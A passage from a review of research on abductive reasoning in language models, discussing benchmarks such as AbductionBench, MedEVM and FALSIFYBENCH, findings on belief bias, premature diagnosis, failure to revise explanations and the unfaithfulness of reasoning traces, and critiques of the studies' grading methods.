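| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 made the fewest unnecessary exceptions, but its rules were several times as long as the other models' and usually failed in new worlds. The new worlds should have been easier, if anything, because Batzoglou had chosen some of the original worlds to defeat simple shortcuts. GPT-5.4 seems to have written rules that pick out the particular cases it was given. A "simple" explanation can mean one with few exceptions or one with a short rule, and in these results the short rules generalized better.

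### When familiar content misleads

Familiar content can also lower a score. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles modeled on Peirce's bag of beans. In one, the rule is that everything that was in the bag is white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The model chooses one of three answers: the balls were in the bag, they were not, or "neither is a good explanation".

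Abe and colleagues tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. Some of their rules fit common sense, some are neutral, and some contradict common sense, such as a rule that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy. GPT-4 answered 47.0 percent of the abductive questions correctly when the rules were sensible and 34.8 percent when they were absurd. With 66 questions of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. But absurd rules lowered the score in all eight combinations of model and prompt, so a real bias seems likely.

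The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, but newer work suggests a related problem. *DERELAB* (2026) tested nine models on default conclusions that new evidence should overturn, and found that nearly all of them accepted evidence for their existing beliefs more readily than evidence against them.

### Is abduction harder than deduction and induction?

*Wiring the 'Why'* pooled results from three earlier studies and found median accuracy of 80.0 percent on deduction, 42.5 percent on abduction and 28.8 percent on induction. Sun and Saparov also found abduction easier than induction for some models. In the tallest hierarchies, Gemma 3 27B accounted for all the observations nearly half the time when it had to infer what kind of thing something was. That fell to about 10 percent when it had to infer that one kind belongs to another, which requires generalizing from several cases.

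In these rankings, abduction could come first or last depending on whether a researcher picked AbductionRules or ProofWriter. GPT-5.4 scores 99.6 percent on AbductionRules, far above the median for deduction, but 21.5 percent on ProofWriter, below the median for induction. The pooled studies also mix answer formats. Guessing works fairly well on one of the deductive datasets, which has true-or-false questions, but is useless on ART's generation task, which is one of the abductive datasets.

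Abe and colleagues made a closer comparison by rearranging the same sentences into 216 abductive and 216 deductive questions. These are GPT-4's results without worked examples, with the first row calculated from their figures:

| Questions | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two statements is correct | 83.3% | 100% |
| "Neither" is correct | 0% | 44.4% |
| All | 41.7% | 72.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the overall gap comes from the "neither" questions, and the answer key for those is debatable. Suppose the rule is that everything white was in the bag, and these balls are white. Then the balls must have been in the bag. By Peirce's definition, the key is correct to reject this statement, because it doesn't explain why the balls are white. But a model asked for the most plausible hypothesis could reasonably choose the one that must be true.

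On the other half of the questions, Llama 3 8B did better on abduction (63.0 percent) than on deduction (55.6 percent). Worked examples in the prompt reduced the overall gap to 9 points for Llama 3 70B but increased it to 67 points for GPT-4.

Test design therefore explains much of the conflict, though probably not all of it. Someone who learns that Fae is a cold dalpist can follow the rules forward and conclude that Fae is sleepy. Working backward from "sleepy" leads to two possible facts, and every additional rule about wumpuses could add another. Using only puzzles with a single missing fact would make the comparison fairer, but it would also remove part of what makes abduction difficult.

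### Does training on abduction transfer?

If abduction is a distinct skill, training on some abductive tasks should improve performance on others more than on unrelated reasoning. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on 2,400 examples from seven datasets, including AbductionRules. They then tested the models on 11 other tasks.

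They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. The model writes four answers to each question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. The reward is

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judge model scores coverage and direction from the tested model's written reasoning. Coverage is the share of observed details that the reasoning addresses. Direction is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it is mixed. A correct answer that covers two of three details and reasons in the right direction would score (1 + 0.67 + 1) / 3, or 0.89.

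Scores rose on all 11 tasks for all four models, by 7.4 points on average. Rewarding correctness alone gave about two thirds of that gain. On NeuLR, the test closest to the puzzles in this section, three of the models gained between 3 and 6 points.

The largest gain was on MuSR's murder mysteries, where guessing would score 50 percent and one model rose from 26.4 to 57.2 percent. All four models scored between 20 and 26 percent before training, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. After training they scored between 47 and 57 percent, which is close to guessing, so much of the gain could come from learning to finish with a valid answer. The average gain on the other ten tasks is about 5.4 points.

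Four of the 11 tasks were controls that don't require abduction, such as predicting an effect from a cause or tracking where people think an object is. Scores on these improved too. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 7.2 points on the controls and 5.5 on the abductive and related tasks, excluding the mysteries. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 5.2 points on the controls and 4.8 on the others. Training on abduction therefore improved performance on new tasks, but there is no sign that it helped abduction in particular.

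The training material did make a difference. Salimi and colleagues also trained these two models on deductive and general reasoning questions, rewarding only correctness, and their average scores fell by 0.8 and 1.7 points. The same procedure with abductive material raised them by 5.9 and 3.8. Abductive questions may teach something broadly useful, such as checking an answer against all the evidence, or this set of general questions may have been poor practice for the 11 tasks.

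### What the puzzles leave out

Sun and Saparov object that tests such as ART mix knowledge of everyday life with the ability to reason from it. The opposite objection is that ordinary abduction requires such knowledge. To prefer rain to street cleaning as the explanation for wet pavement, a person has to know how often each happens. In the puzzles, a hypothesis either makes the observation certain or doesn't, so the model mostly has to search for candidates and check them, which a simple program did perfectly on DeFAb.

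This objection limits what a puzzle score can show. A high score is evidence that a model can work out what would make an observation follow, which is the second step of Peirce's schema, but not that it can judge which explanation is plausible. A low score doesn't mean that a model is bad at everyday explanation either, since GPT-5.4 did well on ART despite its low score on ProofWriter. Sun and Saparov don't claim that success on their puzzles carries over to real tasks. The advantage of the puzzles is that missing knowledge can't explain a model's failure.

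Puzzles could also include the missing priors. For example, a puzzle could involve glorps and frimps, either of which can turn stones blue overnight. It would give glorps the same prior and likelihood as rain in the wet pavement example, and frimps the same ones as street cleaning, so glorps would be the better explanation. A model that chose rain in the familiar version but frimps in this one would probably have relied on what it knew about weather instead of weighing the numbers.

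## Do models use the evidence, seek more and change their explanation?

Most of the tests so far give a model all its evidence at once and score only the answer. In practice, abduction often happens in stages. A doctor suspects a disease, orders a blood test and may have to drop the suspicion when the result comes back. Salimi and colleagues released AbductionBench in November 2026 to cover more of this process. Its 27 datasets come from ten fields, including medicine, everyday events, cybersecurity and computer failures.

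In 21 of the datasets, such as ART and True Detective, the model has all the evidence from the start. In one dataset, the evidence arrives in a fixed sequence, and the model gives an explanation after each part. In the other five, the model must ask questions or run tests to get evidence. Four of these cover medical diagnosis and one covers faults in cloud computing. The eight language models are GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and six open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, four of them very small.

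### How AbductionBench grades written reasoning

For the 21 datasets with all the evidence supplied, Salimi and colleagues had the judge that scored free-form answers, gpt-oss-120b, grade the reasoning traces as well:

1. The judge cuts the trace into steps, copying the model's words exactly.
2. It lists the observations in the question.
3. For each step, it counts such things as newly used observations, comparisons between explanations, and hedges.
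4. A program turns the counts into scores.

Coverage is the share of observations the trace uses. The comparison score is the number of comparisons divided by the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n options. Suppose a mystery has 20 relevant facts and four suspects, and a trace uses 15 of the facts and compares suspects three times. Its coverage is 15/20, or 0.75, and its comparison score is 3/6, or 0.5.

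The table gives averages for Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemma-4-31B:

| Measure | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Did the judge know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations used | 0.72 | 0.61 | No |
| Comparisons made | 0.62 | 0.52 | No |
| Reasoning goes from evidence to explanation | 0.70 | 0.69 | No |
| Helpful steps | 0.72 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Steps that consider the right answer | 0.36 | 0.16 | Yes |

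The two largest differences are partly circular. The judge counts a step as helpful if it moves toward the right answer, so traces that reach that answer naturally have more helpful steps. They also usually discuss that answer, while traces that end in a wrong answer mention the right one only as a rival.

The differences in coverage and comparison don't have this problem, but they could come from combining results from an easy test and a hard one. An ART question has two observations and one pair of hypotheses, so even a short trace can get full marks on both measures. Models also answer ART correctly more often than True Detective. Correct traces would then score higher on average even if using more evidence made no difference within either test. Salimi and colleagues compared traces within each dataset when they studied where in a trace problems occur, but they don't report doing this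 for these averages.

The direction of reasoning made almost no difference, which is a reason to doubt the part of CEDAR-GRPO's training reward that favored reasoning from evidence to explanation.

Incorrect traces also had more unresolved contradictions, starting with their first steps. The judge flags a step if a later step conflicts with it and the model never addresses the conflict. Because the judge has to read the rest of the trace to find an early contradiction, these flags can't serve as an early warning. Longer traces also have more opportunities for contradiction and tend to be less accurate.

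### What a trace leaves out

A trace is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, because the answer may not depend on the reasons in the trace, even though the model writes the trace first. Salimi and colleagues therefore treat traces as text the model wrote, not as a faithful account of its internal computation.

One example is the department store murder in True Detective. In its trace, GPT-5.6-Luna calls Justin Tanner "a likely suspect", rules nobody out, and ends with a plan to check security footage that it can't get. It then answers that Ed Puckett did it. The trace contains no argument for Puckett, so it doesn't show what produced that answer.

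Conversely, a trace could give good reasons that had no influence on the answer. In another True Detective puzzle, GPT-5.6-Luna correctly identified Mary Thornton as a thief in two attempts. It named her in the first sentence of one trace and only at the end of the other. The wording doesn't show when the model's answer became fixed in either attempt.

Some published traces may not be the model's full reasoning. In both detailed murder examples, the GPT and Gemini traces are short paragraphs under headings, which read like summaries. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) excluded the GPT-5 and Gemini series from its trace analysis because these models provided only summaries. If the same is true in AbductionBench, two of the three models in the table above are affected.

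The judge's grades are also uncertain. In MuSR's story about the dancer, Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly chose Clara, but the judge rated its last step, that nothing places Homer at the scene, as harmful. With only two suspects, this is a good reason to choose Clara. Salimi and colleagues present the example as a right answer disconnected from its reasoning, but it looks more like a grading mistake. The judge's error rate is unknown, so such mistakes could be common.

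### When written reasoning helps

Writing out a reasoning trace can change a model's score, whether or not the trace is an accurate record. The largest gains came on puzzles that require combining several stated facts. On NeuLR, where the model has to supply a missing fact, Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 13.3 percent with direct answers to 68.0 percent with written reasoning. The small Qwen models often failed to finish their reasoning, and Salimi and colleagues scored only the completed attempts, so 68.0 percent may be too high. But two small Gemma models also gained 34 points each. GPT-5.6-Luna gained only 6 points, and Gemini-3.8-Flash lost about 3. Writing out the steps seems to help small models catch up with larger ones, which can solve these puzzles without it.

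Written reasoning often lowered scores when models had to propose an open-ended hypothesis. On a test about mechanisms in materials research, GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7 to 64.7 percent. On UNcommonsense, Qwen-3.5-2B fell from 34.7 to 18.7 percent, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78.7 percent with and without written reasoning. The largest fall was on the logic test UniADILR, where Gemma-4-E4B went from 40.0 to 2.7 percent. That test requires an exact match with the reference, so a change in how the model phrases its answers could explain much of the fall.

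On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 percent of the time when its reasoning trace had two steps, but only 53.1 percent when it had eight. The extra steps didn't necessarily cause the errors, since a model probably writes more about a harder question.

Jev chooses among options and gives a probability for each, without producing text. Its maker, TypeSafe AI, calls it a "System One" model, and its public documentation doesn't describe how it works inside. Jev scored well on ART and poorly on True Detective, and its other results also suggest that it does better on short tests than on long ones. On e-CARE, another short test, it scored 88.0 percent, close to the larger language models. On DiagnosisArena, which has long medical cases, it scored 50.7 percent, while the best language model scored 74.7 percent.

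A system can therefore do well on short selection tests without writing any steps. Jev may still use ART's two observations internally on these tests rather than rely on shortcuts. Running it with the observations deleted would help to check this.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

AbductionBench's sequential test uses 50 cases from AthenaBench, a cybersecurity dataset. In each case, the model has to name the group behind a set of cyberattacks. Over four to six turns, it receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's motives, techniques and past attacks, and it names one group after each turn.

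The eight models produced 400 episodes in total. In 78.5 percent of them, the model named the same group at every turn. In seven episodes, the model's first answer was wrong and its final answer was right, and in two, the first was right and the final was wrong. The reported scores imply that about 326 first answers were wrong, so the models corrected only about 2 percent of them after seeing more evidence. Changing the answer more often did not help by itself. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48 percent of its episodes and never named the right group.

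Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation, staying too close to it. That is plausible, but a model that knows nothing about a group can't name it, however much evidence it gets. The first few items may also be the most informative, leaving little reason to change later. Giving the same models all the evidence at once would help to settle this. If they did much better, the problem would be a failure to revise. Salimi and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to minimal for Gemini, and ran each episode only once.

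A medical study that includes this comparison found much more revision. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, divided 1,035 exam-style cases into parts. The models could answer a multiple-choice question at any point and change the answer later. These are results for five of the 11 models on the largest set of cases:

| Model | First answer | Final answer | All evidence at once |
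|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Med42-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 53.3% |

The first three models ended up almost as accurate as if they had received everything at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered 21.7 percent of the cases, and its first two scores exclude them. Models switched from wrong to right answers at up to 10.6 times the rate at which they switched from right to wrong. The two weakest models in the table recovered little or nothing.

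Model size may therefore explain some of the failure to change explanations in AbductionBench, but not all of it, since Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna improved by only 4 and 6 points on the cyberattacks. The answer options probably matter too, because a model given a list can switch to another diagnosis on it. Without a list, it has to come up with the alternative itself, which is also harder in DDXPlus.

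### Stopping too early

The models in that medical study gave more than 55 percent of their answers within the first two turns, despite instructions to wait for enough information. Answering early does little harm if the model can change its answer later. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test, MedEVM, in which the first answer is final. It has 1,050 cases from medical journals, each with about 26 findings and ten possible diagnoses. After each finding, the model either waits or gives its diagnosis.

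An answer counts as premature if the findings so far haven't ruled out all the other diagnoses. Three strong language models marked the point where they do, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. They tested seven models with built-in reasoning off and on:

| Model | Premature, reasoning off | Premature, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
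| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Reasoning doesn't necessarily help models on AbductionBench's sequential test. Switching it on made two capable models commit to a diagnosis far too soon. The models had the medical knowledge, since with reasoning off, those that waited until the evidence was sufficient gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

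The order of the evidence also mattered. By the rules of probability, it shouldn't:

P(H) × P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁) = P(H) × P(E₂ | H) × P(E₁ | H, E₂)

A reasoner given the same evidence in a different order should reach the same conclusion. But when Feng and colleagues rearranged the findings before the sufficient point, 29.0 to 52.9 percent of outcomes changed, depending on the model. Much of this seems to come from stopping early, since a model that stops after five findings has received different evidence under each order. When a model reached the sufficient point under both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities.

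*CLIMB* (2026), which tests models on patients who have two diseases at once, found that a stronger model, GPT-5.6, was affected by the order of the findings. It identified the disease whose findings came first about twice as often as the other, although the two were equally severe and the prompt told it not to stop at one. Missing a second disease is different from sticking with a wrong diagnosis, but both can happen when a model stops searching once one explanation fits.

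Models also choose an answer when every option is wrong, a situation van Fraassen called a "bad lot". *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct answer from 500 medical exam questions. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55 to 81 percent of the time. Instructions that emphasized safety reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

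### Changing an answer without new evidence

Models that keep their answer as evidence accumulates may still give it up when someone disagrees. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models all the findings in a case and asked for a diagnosis. They then suggested a wrong diagnosis, said it came from either experienced clinicians or neighbors with no medical training, and asked the model to reconsider.

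Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbors', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. Giving a clinician's opinion more weight is reasonable, since it is some evidence about a disease, but the size of the effect is sometimes hard to defend. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, scored 71.7 percent on one set of skin cases after the neighbors' advice and 14.1 percent after the clinicians'. Stronger models may resist such advice better, since the seven tested were mostly small and the two with adjustable reasoning used low or minimal settings.

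In a further experiment with GPT-5-mini, the researchers changed only the stated source of the advice, keeping its wording and the rest of the conversation the same. Accuracy was 64.9 percent when the advice was attributed to clinicians and 71.8 percent when it was attributed to neighbors. This kind of experiment shows what influenced the answer without relying on the model's own account. It could also test whether traces are faithful. If changing the source changes the diagnosis but the trace discusses only symptoms, the trace omits something that affected the answer.

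### Asking for the right evidence

In AbductionBench's five interactive datasets, the judge marked each question or test as relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. The share marked relevant fell as episodes went on, from 52 to 25 percent for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37 to 18 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna. Episodes that began with a relevant question or test ended correctly 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent for the rest.

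The fall is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Only long episodes have late questions, and long episodes tend to be difficult. The judge also knew the answer, whereas a doctor has to ask about diseases that turn out to be absent. A question that rules out a dangerous alternative can be a good one even if it looks irrelevant afterward. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it compares models' choices with a ranking made with hindsight, which no doctor could be expected to match. Three facts ranked this way raised the average probability of the right diagnosis by 0.298, while facts that models chose for themselves raised it more slowly.

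Braitsch and colleagues gave 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds, to 32 stronger models, many with reasoning on. The models could request one item at a time, such as a scan or a genetic test, before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, where they often missed genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 percent.

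By the last round, the models had fully corrected 34.4 percent of the first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, but the rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight and Claude Opus 4.5 all six, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14. These rates are rough because each model had so few cases, but they suggest that not all language models fail to revise.

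About half of the fully correct first diagnoses scored lower in later rounds, partly because each round required a more specific diagnosis. In one case, most models first identified a bone marrow disorder and then correctly updated to acute leukemia, but they lost credit because they didn't give the leukemia's complete classification.

### Testing a hypothesis

Seeking evidence well includes looking for results that could prove a hypothesis wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) studies this with a guessing game. The model gets three examples of a hidden category and can ask whether other things belong to it. Suppose the category is "animals", but the three examples are all vertebrates. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and asks about a dog, a frog and a trout will get a yes each time. It has to ask about an invertebrate, such as a snail, to discover that the category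 is broader.

The game involves induction, since the model must find a general rule, but the same habit matters when testing an explanation. GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, predicted a yes in only 27.3 percent of its tests and found the category in 75 percent of games. Models without built-in reasoning predicted a yes in 66 to 82 percent of their tests, and the best of them found the category in 41 percent of games. Reasoning seems to help here, although it made models stop too early in MedEVM. It wasn't enough by itself, since the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano found the category in only 12 percent of games.

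Scientific work requires the model to design its own tests. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on tasks such as identifying unknown chemicals. In 68 percent of the traces, the model gathered some evidence and didn't use it. In 26 percent, it revised a belief after a refutation. Not all of the other 74 percent are failures, because a model had nothing to revise if its first hypothesis was right. A language model labeled the traces, and its labels matched human ones 95.7 percent of the time on a sample of 25. AbductionBench has no such check.

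In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) secretly changed the rules of formal systems and had models investigate. The models often recognized that a system had changed but struggled to work out which rules were responsible. Letting them reason more helped only modestly, though the researchers call this finding preliminary.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that two models could easily compare results with an explanation's stated predictions but had trouble deriving those predictions themselves. When models were told what each candidate explanation predicted, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.91. When they had to work out the predictions, the scores fell to 0.65 and 0.56. In live investigations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.58 and GPT-5.1 only 0.12. In one live session, an agent committed to an explanation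 before running an experiment that could decisively test it. The explanation predicted a result of 0.79, and the experiment gave 0.60.
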